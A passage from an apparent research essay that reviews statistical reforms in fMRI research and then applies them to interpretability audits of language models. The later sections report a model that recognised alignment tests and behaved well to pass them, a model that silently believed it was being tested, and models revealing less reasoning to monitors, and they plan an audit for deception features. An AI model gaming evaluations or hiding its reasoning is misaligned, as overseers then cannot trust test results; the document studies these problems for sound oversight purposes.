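| Yeung | 388 | 2017 | 4% |

The surveys suggest that uncorrected results had become rare by 2016. The fall from 41% to 4% is not a reliable measure of the change, because the first three surveys cover nearly the same years, so much of the gap between them must come from how each one picked and judged its papers. In 2016, *NeuroImage: Clinical* announced that it would no longer consider papers that relied on uncorrected results.

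Researchers were slower to adopt corrections that work well. Cluster inference is unreliable at a cluster-defining threshold of 0.01, yet 53% of the 270 papers in Yeung's survey that used clusters had a threshold more lenient than 0.001 or did not report one. The earlier figure was about 61%. The share of papers that used 0.001 or stricter was 71% for SPM, 38% for AFNI and 23% for FSL. SPM had a stricter default than FSL, so many researchers probably just kept the default. If so, changing a default may do more than publishing a guideline. (Some of these papers probably also went through analysis before the 2016 study of cluster failure came out.)

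Permutation tests were rarer still. Poldrack and colleagues found none in the 65 papers they surveyed, and at most 17 of the 371 papers with corrected results in Yeung's survey used one. Poldrack and colleagues also found nine papers in which researchers ran the main analysis in FSL or SPM but used another tool for the correction, although both packages have their own correction methods. Switching takes extra work, and they worried that researchers were looking for a more lenient method.

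Practice can follow guidance, though. *Trends in the sample size, statistics, and contributions to the BrainMap database* covers ten years of meta-analyses that pool published activation coordinates. In each year of the early 2010s, over 80% of these meta-analyses controlled the false discovery rate voxel by voxel. That method became less common from 2016, when a methods paper recommended against it, and cluster inference with a familywise correction largely replaced it.

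Some researchers still make up their own thresholds. *A citation analysis of (f)MRI papers that cited Lieberman and Cunningham (2009)* (Yeung, 2024) examined 225 papers from 2019 to 2022 that cited a well-known defence of uncorrected thresholds. Of the 152 that cited it to justify their threshold, 30 used one of the two thresholds it recommends and 44 used a proper correction. The remaining 78 used a different combination of uncorrected p-value and cluster size, and 51 of those gave no reason for their choice. The survey covered only papers that cited the defence, so it doesn't measure how common the practice is overall.

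### What stricter thresholds cost

Matthew Lieberman and William Cunningham argued that researchers worried too much about false positives. Later studies can expose a false positive, but a study that misses a real effect and reports nothing leaves no result for a meta-analysis to combine with others.

Strict thresholds do miss many real effects. Poldrack and colleagues calculated that a voxel must reach a test statistic of about 5.1 to pass a typical whole-brain correction. When they measured responses to a gambling task in 186 people, only 10% of voxels in the relevant regions had an effect larger than half a standard deviation. The table gives the chance of detecting a true effect of that size at this threshold, treating the test statistic as normally distributed.

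| People scanned | Uncorrected threshold of 0.001 | Whole-brain correction |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 33% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 97% | 45% |
| 200 | over 99% | 97% |

The median single-group study in 2015 had 28.5 people. A lenient threshold would help such a study detect more, but the popular rule of accepting clusters of at least ten voxels at p < 0.001 produced false clusters in most analyses of resting scans. With 200 people, a study can use the strict threshold and still detect nearly as much.

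The other half of the argument assumes that someone will repeat the study. Poldrack and colleagues found surprisingly few direct replications in neuroimaging. They describe one team that tried to replicate 17 reported links between brain structure and behaviour. Only one attempt favoured an effect of the original size over no effect, and eight favoured no effect.

Researchers can also gain statistical power by testing fewer regions, such as one or two chosen in advance. Poldrack and colleagues recommend this only if researchers register the exact regions first, because someone who has seen the results can nearly always find an earlier paper that seems to justify a region.

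### Showing what falls below the threshold

Researchers can keep a strict threshold and still show the results that fall below it. In 2012, Elena Allen, Erik Erhardt and Vince Calhoun proposed outlining the significant regions and showing them in full colour, while the rest of the map fades as the statistics get weaker. Taylor and colleagues took up the proposal in 2025 and gave several examples of what conventional maps hide.

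In one, people performed a task that required ignoring distracting symbols. The conventional map showed a single cluster on the right side of the brain, suggesting that only the right side is involved. The faded map also showed a weaker response in the matching place on the left. Another began with 47 people and removed one at a time. Removing one person cut the number of significant clusters by 25% in one case and raised it by 18% in another, while the faded maps hardly changed.

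Colleagues had objected that the extra colour complicates interpretation, and that clinicians need definite regions. Taylor and colleagues reply that the outlines still mark the same significant regions, and that a clinician's judgement is a better way to weigh borderline evidence than a software threshold. They think uploading the full map to a repository is useful but not enough, because many readers will never download it.

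Taylor and colleagues argue from worked examples and did not test whether people who see faded maps draw better conclusions. A reader who expects activity somewhere might treat a faint patch of noise there as confirmation. Most major software packages can now draw faded maps, but Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that few researchers use such maps.

### Reporting standards

An analysis has to be described fully before anyone can check it. *Guidelines for reporting an fMRI study* (Poldrack, Fletcher and colleagues, 2008) provided a checklist of what to report. Eight years later, Poldrack and colleagues still could not tell which correction for multiple testing had been used in 22 of the 65 papers they examined.

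In 2016, a committee of the Organization for Human Brain Mapping (OHBM) issued more detailed guidelines, the COBIDAS report. According to *Can We Standardize Clinical Functional Neuroimaging Procedures?*, they cover seven areas: experimental design, image acquisition, preprocessing, statistical modelling, results, data sharing and reproducibility. *Reproducible brain PET data analysis* (Naseri, Ramakrishnapillai and Carmichael, 2024) cites a review of 160 fMRI papers, which found that 85% described the study design clearly, 80% the registration to a common space and 77% the correction for head movement.

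Those are basic steps, and reporting is worse in neurofeedback studies, where people see live feedback on their own brain activity. *Quality and denoising in real‐time functional magnetic resonance imaging neurofeedback* examines 128 of these studies and concludes that many processing steps probably went unreported.

Good reporting also does not make a study informative, though it does make a study's weaknesses easier to see. *Neural regions associated with memories of Recalled Experiences of Death* follows the COBIDAS guidelines, but it reports 15 participants and a calculated 55% power to detect a medium-sized effect.

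Even a long description of an analysis can leave out something essential. Naseri and colleagues tried to reproduce the processing of PET scans, which track a radioactive tracer in the brain, from a large public study of Alzheimer's disease. The documentation omitted several steps and one program was obsolete, so Naseri's team had to contact the original team. The reproduced values for 11 people eventually matched the official ones almost perfectly.

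### Shared data

Before 2014, researchers sharing scans through the OpenfMRI archive had to send them to a curator, who helped rearrange the files by hand. *The Past, Present, and Future of the Brain Imaging Data Structure (BIDS)* (2023) traces the BIDS standard back to this bottleneck. BIDS prescribes how to organise and describe the files, so a program can check a dataset automatically.

OpenfMRI's successor, OpenNeuro, opened in June 2017 and accepts only data in this format. *The OpenNeuro resource for sharing of neuroscience data* reports that it held 604 datasets from 20,989 participants in October 2021, and *The Aphasia Recovery Cohort, an open-source chronic stroke repository* gives a later count of 922 datasets from 35,946 participants. According to *The BRAIN Initiative data-sharing ecosystem*, contributors can keep a dataset private for 36 months, with a possible extension of a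 year. After that, anyone may use it for any purpose. NeuroVault, a separate site, stores statistical maps, including unthresholded ones.

Naseri and colleagues also cite a 2022 survey of 283 fMRI researchers. Of those who answered the questions on sharing, 66% had shared raw data, but only 54% intended to do so with their next paper. Respondents named consent forms and ethics boards as obstacles. People who answer a survey about open science are probably more interested in it than most, so the true figures may be lower.

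The best evidence for data sharing is that it has helped researchers find errors. Eklund and colleagues could test cluster inference because other laboratories had made their resting-state scans public, but the data needed to recheck most of the studies that might be affected had not been shared.

Sharing unpublished results can also show whether the published ones are typical. In *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings*, Makin, Tyson-Carr and colleagues (2022) released everything their laboratory had collected on an EEG response to symmetrical images. The response averaged −1.14 microvolts in published work and −0.80 in unpublished work, and the published experiments had fewer participants. Publication bias would produce this pattern. Makin and colleagues doubt that bias is a serious problem here, since the experiments used different images and tasks. Outsiders could not have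 examined the question from the published papers alone.

### Common software and common errors

fMRIPrep is a free program that carries out the early steps of an fMRI analysis, such as correcting for head movement and registering the brain to a template. It also writes a description of what it did, with software versions. In the survey that Naseri and colleagues cite, 66% of 183 researchers had used packaged tools of this kind, most often fMRIPrep.

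Poldrack and colleagues recommend established software over a laboratory's own code because more users are likely to notice a mistake. Their own article illustrates the risk, since two software errors had changed results in the version they first posted online. But a bug in AFNI's cluster tool survived for 15 years despite wide use. By their count, 1,362 publications before 2015 mentioned the tool or its predecessor. That bug had a small effect, but a worse one could bias many laboratories' results in the same direction, and their agreement would then look like replication.

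Requiring everyone to use one workflow would be risky, and Poldrack and colleagues oppose it because different studies seem to benefit from different workflows. In a multiverse analysis, the researcher instead runs many defensible analyses on the same data and reports them all. In an early example, Carp applied 6,912 workflows to a single dataset and found that the results varied much more in some brain regions than in others.

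A multiverse analysis shows which findings depend on the analyst's choices, but not which choices are right. It can also miss an error that affects every workflow. The false clusters along a vein in the Oulu scans, for instance, might appear in any analysis that did not clean the data properly.

### Plans made in advance

Researchers who preregister a study deposit their hypotheses and analysis plan before they collect data, so that readers can later tell planned tests from exploratory ones. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan and agrees to publish the results whatever they are. Preregistration is meant to limit the choices researchers make after seeing the data, and registered reports should also keep null results from going unpublished.

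In the 2022 survey, 57.6% of researchers had preregistered an fMRI study and 14.1% had written a registered report. Only 55% of those who had preregistered were willing to preregister their next study. Preregistration is much less common in some areas. *A systematic review of fMRI neurofeedback reporting and effects in clinical populations* found that 10 of 62 studies were preregistered. None of the ten had a detailed statistical plan, which left open most of the choices that preregistration should settle.

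Researchers also depart from their plans. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* reports an analysis by Peter Clayson and colleagues of 385 preregistered EEG studies and registered reports. Of the 92 that led to published papers, only 15 followed their plans completely. Changing a plan can be sensible, but readers need to know about it. Clayson suspects that busy researchers often don't bother to report small changes.

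The evidence for registered reports is better. In a comparison by Anne Scheel and colleagues, cited in OHBM's *Registered Reports (RRs) in Neuroscience* (2026), 96% of standard papers reported positive results, but only 44% of registered reports did. Allen and Mehler's *Open science challenges, benefits and tips in early career and beyond* (2019) also found that null results were substantially more common in registered reports.

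Such a large gap is hard to explain without publication bias or flexible analysis in the standard papers. But part of it may arise because researchers choose whether to use registered reports and may prefer them for doubtful hypotheses. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 standard papers on similar topics, and rated the registered reports as much more rigorous and no less creative. Scheel's comparison concerned psychology, and the ratings covered psychology and neuroscience together, so the effect on fMRI research is unknown.

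Registered reports are slow. At the 2026 meeting, an editor said the median time from submission to acceptance at the Nature research journals was three years. Céline Provins, who wrote two registered reports during her doctorate, waited nine and eleven months for approval of her plans but still recommended the format. A simulation she ran before submitting one plan showed that her statistical model would not work at any sample size. Reviewers of the other plan persuaded her team not to scan participants with their eyes closed, because participants often fall asleep that way.

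Peter Bandettini, who edits the journal *Aperture Neuro*, objected that the format suits only some research. He described his own method as collecting some data, inspecting it thoroughly and refining the question before running a decisive experiment. He argued that a plan fixed in advance would interfere with this process, and that reviewers may understand the experiment less well than the person running it. He also warned that a null result may only mean that something in the experiment went wrong. Poldrack and colleagues would allow such exploration if researchers label it as exploratory and check the results on separate data.

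Registered reports remain a small part of the literature. By the time of the meeting, Peer Community In, a platform that reviews them independently of journals, had received nearly 900 submissions and approved 310 plans. OHBM was still asking its members about a possible registered reports track.

### More people, or more data from each person

Poldrack and colleagues used genetics as their model for larger samples. Geneticists used to test a few plausible genes in small studies, and most of the findings failed to replicate. They then formed consortia that tested the whole genome in tens or hundreds of thousands of people. One such study found two genetic associations with brain volume, and both replicated in two samples of over 10,000 people each. It found no association for a set of candidate genes from earlier papers.

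Neuroimaging has consortia too, such as ENIGMA, and Marek and colleagues combined large datasets to show that most links between brain measures and traits are weak. Sample sizes in ordinary studies have grown slowly. The median in Yeung's survey was 33 people, and only 5% of the studies had more than 100. Poldrack and colleagues admit that larger samples will mean fewer studies and will be hardest on junior researchers.

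Some researchers instead scan a few people for many hours. Suppose one hour of scanning measures a person's response with a standard error of 2, true responses vary across people with a standard deviation of 1, and the budget covers 40 hours.

| Design | Standard error for one person | Standard error for the group average |
|---|---|---|
| 40 people, 1 hour each | 2.0 | 0.35 |
| 4 people, 10 hours each | 0.63 | 0.59 |

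The first design is better for estimating the average response in a population, and the second for studying how a particular brain works. Poldrack and colleagues accept the second for rare patients, as long as nobody generalises the results to the population.

### Which reforms have evidence behind them

The table ranks the reforms by how direct the evidence is that they make findings more accurate. The order is a judgement and has little to do with how widely researchers adopted each reform. For example, few used permutation tests in 2017, while fMRIPrep spread quickly.

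| Rank | Reform | Evidence of more accurate findings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permutation tests and strict cluster thresholds | Strong, from scans with no effect to find, although one-group tests can still fail |
| 2 | Larger samples | Strong, from replication in separate data |
| 3 | More data per person | Good for claims about those people, since longer scans are more reliable |
| 4 | Registered reports | Moderate, from far fewer positive results and higher ratings, though little of it is specific to fMRI |
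| 5 | Shared data and unthresholded maps | Indirect, from errors and agreement that others found in them |
| 6 | Multiverse analysis | Shows which findings are fragile, but not which are correct |
| 7 | Preregistration without review of the plan | Weak, since plans are often vague and papers often depart from them |
| 8 | Reporting standards, standard preprocessing and faded maps | No direct evidence |

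The reforms in the bottom row may still be worthwhile, because unclear reporting can make it impossible to check whether researchers followed the others.

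## Which safeguards an interpretability audit should adopt

An interpretability audit examines a model's internals to support a claim about how the model behaves or what it relies on. Developers now run such audits before releasing models, so a mistake in pooling attribution maps can affect whether a model is released.

### How developers use internal evidence now

When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0%. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass them. Anthropic's interpretability researchers then subtracted a direction associated with evaluation awareness from the model's internal activity, and the rate rose to about 8%.

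This is stronger evidence than a feature merely being active during tests, because the behaviour changed when the researchers intervened. But the model may have behaved worse either because it no longer noticed the test or because subtracting any large direction makes it behave worse. Subtracting random directions of the same length would help distinguish these, since it should produce a similar rise only if the second explanation is right. Nanda and colleagues also describe the fix as partial, so a model that didn't notice the test at all might misbehave more than 8% of the time.

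*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that translates a language model's internal activity into text. The method trains two copies of the model together, one to describe a pattern of activity in words and the other to reconstruct the pattern from that description. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. The training rewards good reconstruction and does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other interpretability techniques and by varying the prompts.

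An auditor who counts how often such descriptions mention testing is again pooling across transcripts. The count means little unless it is compared with the count from ordinary conversations, where nothing suggests a test.

Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that tools of this kind underlie monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They are increasingly needed because newer models reveal less of their reasoning in what they write. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

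### Proposed standards

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a simplified model of the network, which should give the same answers as the network to a chosen set of questions. For a circuit, one such question is what the network outputs when everything outside the circuit takes its values from an altered prompt. The error of an explanation e is

L(e) = E[D(the network's answer, the answer from e)]

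where D measures how far apart two answers are, and E is the average over the questions. The paper asks researchers to:

1. State the behaviour, the inputs, the questions, the kind of explanation they will accept and the measure of error.
2. Report the error that remains for their best explanation, which may still fit badly.
3. Work out whether the evidence singles out one explanation, and report all the candidates if it does not.
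4. Estimate how much the result varies with the data, the random seed and the analysis.
5. Compare the result with null models.
6. Say whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and which alternatives remain open.

A researcher can follow the first step and still choose questions that favour a preferred explanation. The paper accepts this and asks only that readers can see the choice. But asking fewer questions cannot make an explanation unique. Two circuits that answer every question correctly will still be tied after the researcher drops some questions, and any circuit that failed only on the dropped questions will then be tied with them. The third step is the hardest, since nobody can list every circuit in a large network that fits equally well. An auditor can at least report the candidates that several different searches find.

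Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, begin with two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly correct but could not be compared directly because their methods differed. They propose a public platform for replications, criticisms and negative results, which are now scattered across forums, chat servers and private messages. Researchers would turn lessons from this material into guidelines, and a tracking system would link each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it.

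Their draft guidelines pair common pitfalls with checks. For example, an SAE feature may miss some cases of its concept because other features have absorbed them, so an auditor should measure how many cases it catches. Activation patching can give different results with different corrupted prompts, so an auditor should try several kinds. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026), which audits ten interpretability papers, makes the narrower demand that researchers disclose the identification assumptions behind their causal claims.

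The tracking system may be the most useful part for audits. If later work shows that a "deception" feature detects denials instead, everyone who relied on the label could find the conclusions they need to revisit. But nobody has tested the proposal at scale. Lan and colleagues warn against trusting an audit system before people have refined it in practice, or treating a completed checklist as proof of quality. Their caution is consistent with neuroimaging's experience, where there is no direct evidence that reporting checklists made findings more accurate.

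### Predictions that failed in public

A few interpretability researchers have started to preregister their studies. In *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, Richards (2026) studied the geometry of activity in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. Holonomy measures how far a pair of axes has rotated after being carried around a tiny loop. Richards predicted more holonomy on planes defined by two active SAE features than on planes defined by one active and one inactive feature, and decided in advance that only a difference of at least 25% would count as support.

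The result was the opposite of the prediction. At 390 points in the network's activity space, the planes with two active features had 26% less holonomy (95% confidence interval 14 to 36% less). Without a registered plan, it would have been easy to invent a reason for this result and claim to have predicted it.

The plan could not establish what the measurement meant. In a later check, differences in how the loop stretched and sheared the axes accounted for about 40% of the variation in the result, so some of the effect may come from the measuring method. The verdict rule was also rather coarse, because it gave the same verdict of "falsified" to a second prediction, about the size of the activity, whose interval included zero.

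In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained small language models that learned to continue "Sue cried because" with "she", then lost the rule later in the same training run. They kept a ledger of 42 registered predictions, of which 22 passed, 12 failed, and 8 could not be scored because a validity check had failed. One failure missed its threshold by 0.008. They also set aside three random seeds for a later replication and have not looked at the results.

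A pass rate of 22 out of 34 is far below the 96% rate of positive results in ordinary psychology papers. These are only two studies, by researchers who chose to register, and Li and Sreedhar mostly measured behaviour during training. The two studies show that preregistration is feasible in this field and that failures then get reported, but without a comparison group they can't show that it makes findings more accurate.

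### Whether cheap experiments need a plan

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) argues that even cheap experiments benefit from preregistration, because cost no longer limits how many versions a researcher can try. Someone who tries 20 independent versions of an experiment with no real effect has a 64% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. John Horton and colleagues took the opposite view in 2023, arguing that when an experiment on a language model costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of preregistering it.

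To show how much the version matters, Vaccaro ran 2,430 variants of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. The results ranged from strong anchoring to strong reverse anchoring. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented their agreement as a robustness check.

Horton and colleagues' view is partly right, because anyone who doubts a result that takes little compute can repeat it. Repeating it with fresh prompts will expose a result that came from redrawing the prompts until a lucky sample appeared, but if the original researcher tried many wordings or settings and reported the one that worked, a repeat with that choice will work too. Vaccaro points out that shared code has the same limitation, since it reproduces the reported analysis without revealing the abandoned ones.

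In interpretability, the analyst's choices seem to be the bigger problem. In Mahale's study of circuits, the conclusion depended far more on the analyst's settings than on the sample of prompts. This makes the case for preregistration stronger than one might expect in a field where experiments are easy to run.

A researcher can also explore first and register whichever analysis worked best afterwards. In Vaccaro's template, researchers report the number of prompts and models in their pilot work, but a dishonest researcher could lie. An audit can guard against this better if someone else writes the test scenarios and withholds them until the auditor has submitted the analysis code.

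AI agents make the search even easier. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, had agents built on four language models test one hypothesis on each of three datasets, for a total of 4,946 runs. They told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and encouraged others to hunt for support. The share of agents that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between these extremes, depending on the dataset.

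A separate AI auditor rejected 57% of the runs that were most strongly encouraged to hunt, compared with 21% of those told that the hypothesis was implausible. Even among the runs that passed, the prompt still shifted the conclusions. Better models may make fewer errors, but much of the disagreement came from choices that a human expert could defend. Bertran and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the prompts they gave their agents and report the whole range of results, which the same agents can produce with little effort.

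### Planning an audit of 1,000 transcripts

In this invented example, an auditor wants to know whether any SAE features are more active when a model deceives its user. The auditor has 50 scenarios. In one, a customer asks about a fault that the model's instructions tell it to conceal. The auditor runs each scenario until the model produces 10 deceptive transcripts and 10 honest ones, for a total of 1,000. The SAE has 32,000 features.

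Collecting the transcripts may take more resources than analysing them. If the model deceives in 5% of runs, each scenario takes about 200 runs, or 10,000 across all scenarios.

Before looking at any features, the auditor writes down the claim that, in scenarios like those the team writes, the feature is more active on average in deceptive transcripts than in honest ones. The auditor also specifies the layer, the method of averaging over tokens, the test and the smallest difference that would matter. This prevents the claim from being changed to suit the results. Writing the plan takes perhaps a day or two, and it narrows the conclusion, since a claim about real use would require scenarios drawn from real conversations.

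The auditor then assigns 25 scenarios to selection and 25 to testing, keeping all 20 transcripts from a scenario together. For each feature, scenario j gives one number:

dⱼ = mean activity in the deceptive transcripts − mean activity in the honest ones

In the selection half, the auditor ranks the features by the t-statistic of these 25 numbers and keeps the top 20. Even if no feature were related to deception, the top 20 would have t-statistics above about 3.65, or average differences of more than 0.73 standard deviations. Reporting those figures would be double dipping, so the auditor computes new ones from the test half. With 20 features, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025, which requires a t-statistic of about 3.1 in the direction found in the selection half.

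Splitting makes the audit miss more real effects. The table gives approximate chances for a feature with a real effect, assuming that the features are independent and that few others have real effects.

| True average difference, in standard deviations across scenarios | Reaches the top 20 | Passes the test if selected | Both | Passes a Bonferroni test of all features on all 50 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
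| 0.5 | 16% | 30% | 5% | 7% |
| 0.8 | 63% | 80% | 51% | 65% |
| 1.0 | 89% | 96% | 86% | 95% |

Testing everything on all 50 scenarios would be better for detecting features, but the split is worth the loss in detection because it gives unbiased effect sizes and lets the auditor select features by any method, including reading transcripts. Neither design is likely to detect a difference of 0.5, so a null result does not show that the model lacks features with a difference of that size.

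### Testing by scenario

To calculate the p-values, the auditor swaps the "deceptive" and "honest" labels for whole scenarios at random, which reverses the sign of dⱼ. 25 scenarios allow over 33 million patterns of swaps, but a random sample of 10,000 is enough. This takes seconds on stored data.

Treating the 500 test transcripts as independent would greatly inflate the false positive rate. Suppose a feature's difference averages zero over all possible scenarios but varies between them with a standard deviation of 1, and transcripts of the same kind within a scenario also vary with a standard deviation of 1. The transcript-level test would use a standard error of 0.10 instead of the correct 0.22. Its false positive rate would be about 10% instead of 0.25%, so on average two of the 20 features would pass even if none had a real average difference.

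### Ruling out other explanations

A feature that passes is more active in deceptive transcripts from new scenarios, but it may be responding to something that merely accompanies deception. The auditor can compare the result with several null models:

- **Words alone:** a simple classifier sees only the text. If it separates the transcripts just as well, the feature may be detecting a turn of phrase, such as a denial.
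- **Another author:** the model reads deceptive transcripts that a different model wrote. If the feature is equally active, it probably responds to deceptive text and not to the model's own decision to deceive.
- **Random directions:** the auditor replaces the SAE's directions with random ones and repeats the selection and the test. If as many directions pass, the SAE's training has contributed nothing to the result.

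The classifier and the random directions need no new runs of the model, and the transcripts by another author need only one reading each. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that twenty random draws are enough for a single test at the 0.05 level. Testing each of the 20 features separately at 0.0025 would take 399 draws.

To support a claim that the model relies on a feature, the auditor also has to suppress that feature and run the scenarios again. This can take many runs when the behaviour is uncommon. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deception from 5% to 2.5% of runs, the auditor needs about 900 runs with the feature suppressed and 900 with a comparison feature suppressed. More are needed if runs of the same scenario tend to have similar outcomes.

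### Reporting the result

Suppose three features pass. For each one, the auditor reports the average difference in the test half with a confidence interval, and compares that difference with the minimum specified in the plan. Otherwise, readers could mistake a reliable but trivial difference for an important one.

The auditor also tests each scenario separately, comparing its 10 deceptive transcripts with its 10 honest ones. If a feature passes in 15 of the 25 scenarios at a threshold of 0.05, the lower limit on its prevalence is about 39%. The auditor therefore cannot say with 95% confidence that the feature distinguishes deception in most scenarios, even though it passed in most of those tested. These tests need no additional transcripts.

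Next, the auditor repeats the whole analysis with other defensible settings. Two SAEs, two layers, three ways of averaging over tokens and two models for labelling deception make 24 analyses. Feature numbers do not match between SAEs, so the auditor compares the conclusions rather than individual features. If no second SAE is available, training one is the largest part of the work.

Mahale offers a rule for deciding whether the conclusion is stable enough. If π is the share of analyses that lead to the commonest conclusion and α is the disagreement an auditor will tolerate, the evidence is fit to file with a regulator when

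π ≥ 1 − α

With a tolerance of 20%, at least 20 of the 24 analyses must agree. Mahale's own study of GPT-2 small fell well short of this. Even when the statement was vague enough to have only two possible versions, the more common one reached only 73%.

The rule applies to conclusions, not to the circuits behind them. That distinction mattered in that study, where most of the variation in circuit size came from how the analyst replaced a component's activity, but the conclusions depended most on the measure used to judge a circuit. Standardising the replacement method would have made the circuits more alike in size but left the conclusions nearly as unstable. The tentative standard of 0.8 for overlap between circuits could mislead an auditor in a similar way, because circuits could meet it while the conclusions still varied.

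Finally, the auditor publishes the scores of all 32,000 features in all 50 scenarios. These 1.6 million numbers fit in a file of a few megabytes, and other researchers can use them to see which features narrowly failed and to try a different threshold. Publishing the scenarios too would be riskier, because the transcripts may contain dangerous material and a developer could train a model on them, which would spoil them for the next audit. The auditor can publish the scores and give the scenarios only to a second auditor.

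### Which safeguards carry over

The table sorts the safeguards from neuroimaging by how well they suit an interpretability audit, a judgement based on the evidence in the earlier sections.

| Safeguard | Carries over | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Separate data for selection and measurement | Directly | New scenarios are easier to get than new volunteers |
| Correction for multiple testing | Directly | Bonferroni works for any set of locations |
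| Publishing scores without a threshold | Directly | The files are small, though confidentiality can be a problem |
| Random-effects tests and permutation | With changes | The auditor has to decide which inputs count as one observation |
| A common space | With changes | Attention heads have fixed addresses, but token positions and SAE features need matching |
| Null data | With changes | No single null model plays the part of a resting scan |
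| Prevalence estimates | With changes | The auditor has to create repetitions of each input |
| Preregistration | With changes | The plan should disclose pilot work and list every analysis |
| Blurring and cluster inference | Poorly | Attention heads and SAE features have no meaningful neighbours |
| Larger samples | Poorly on their own | More transcripts from the same scenarios add little information |
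| Databases of past studies for judging selectivity | Poorly | A feature in one SAE may have no equivalent in another |

An auditor with little time should start with the safeguards that carry over directly from neuroimaging, because they are among the quickest to apply. The next step should be to choose the unit of observation, because choosing the wrong one raised the false positive rate fortyfold in the example.

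### Exploration and usefulness

Rules like these can leave room for exploration, though researchers may object that they would stifle it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explicitly exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. In the worked example, the auditor can use the selection half of the scenarios to browse features, follow hunches and try fifty ways of ranking the features without affecting the validity of the test, but only the other half is then available for testing.

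Another objection is that interpretability should be judged by its usefulness. Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a shift from reverse-engineering networks towards solving practical problems and measuring progress by results. On this view, if a tool helps auditors find hidden misbehaviour, it matters less whether anyone can say exactly what its features represent.

Practical tests make some safeguards less important. An auditor who uses a feature only to choose which transcripts to read can tolerate a slightly wrong label. But researchers also have to measure usefulness. Suppose auditors with a new tool find the planted misbehaviour in 14 of 20 models, and auditors without it find 12. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −19 to +39, so the tool might help a great deal or do harm. A fair test also needs a placebo, such as the same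 interface showing random features, in case auditors do better only because they look harder. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues more generally that a benchmark of usefulness can also produce false discoveries if it lacks a null model and an estimate of uncertainty.

### When the behaviour is rare

The most serious objection to correcting for multiple testing is that the audit may then miss rare behaviour. The corrections limit false alarms, but in a safety audit a missed danger may do far more harm than a false alarm.

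The worked example is poorly suited to rare effects. Suppose a feature distinguishes deception in 8 of the 25 test scenarios and shows no difference at all in the others. However large the eight differences are, the permutation test cannot give a p-value below 1/2⁸, or 0.0039, so the feature fails. The scenarios may also leave out the behaviour. If 2% of all possible scenarios trigger it, a random set of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none of them.

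An auditor who is searching for danger should therefore choose a threshold by weighing the harm of missing a real problem against the time wasted on false alarms. Suppose it takes an hour to investigate a suspicious feature, and missing a real problem does as much harm as wasting 1,000 hours. Investigating is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real problem is above 1 in 1,000. An uncorrected threshold of 0.001 would flag about 32 of the 32,000 features by chance, and investigating them would waste about 32 hours, far less than the 1,000 hours equivalent to missing one real problem.

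The argument for flagging features at a lenient threshold resembles Lieberman and Cunningham's defence of lenient thresholds in fMRI, which relied on follow-up studies that few researchers ran. The argument is stronger for an audit because an auditor can investigate every flagged feature the same week, provided that the report does not present unchecked flags as findings. The investigation may not need statistics, because one transcript in which the model clearly deceives its user proves that the model can deceive.

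Before treating a clean result as evidence of safety, the auditor should find out how often the procedure detects a problem that is really there. One way is to train copies of the model to have the rare behaviour, then audit them with the same procedure. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a similar test in which AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, and agents with the text descriptions did better than those with baseline tools.

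Suppose the auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has the behaviour. If the procedure detects the behaviour in 90% of the copies trained to have it, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1%. If it detects the behaviour in only 30% of them, the chance falls only to about 7%. Both figures assume that a planted behaviour is as hard to find as one that arose by itself, but the planted one may well be easier to find.
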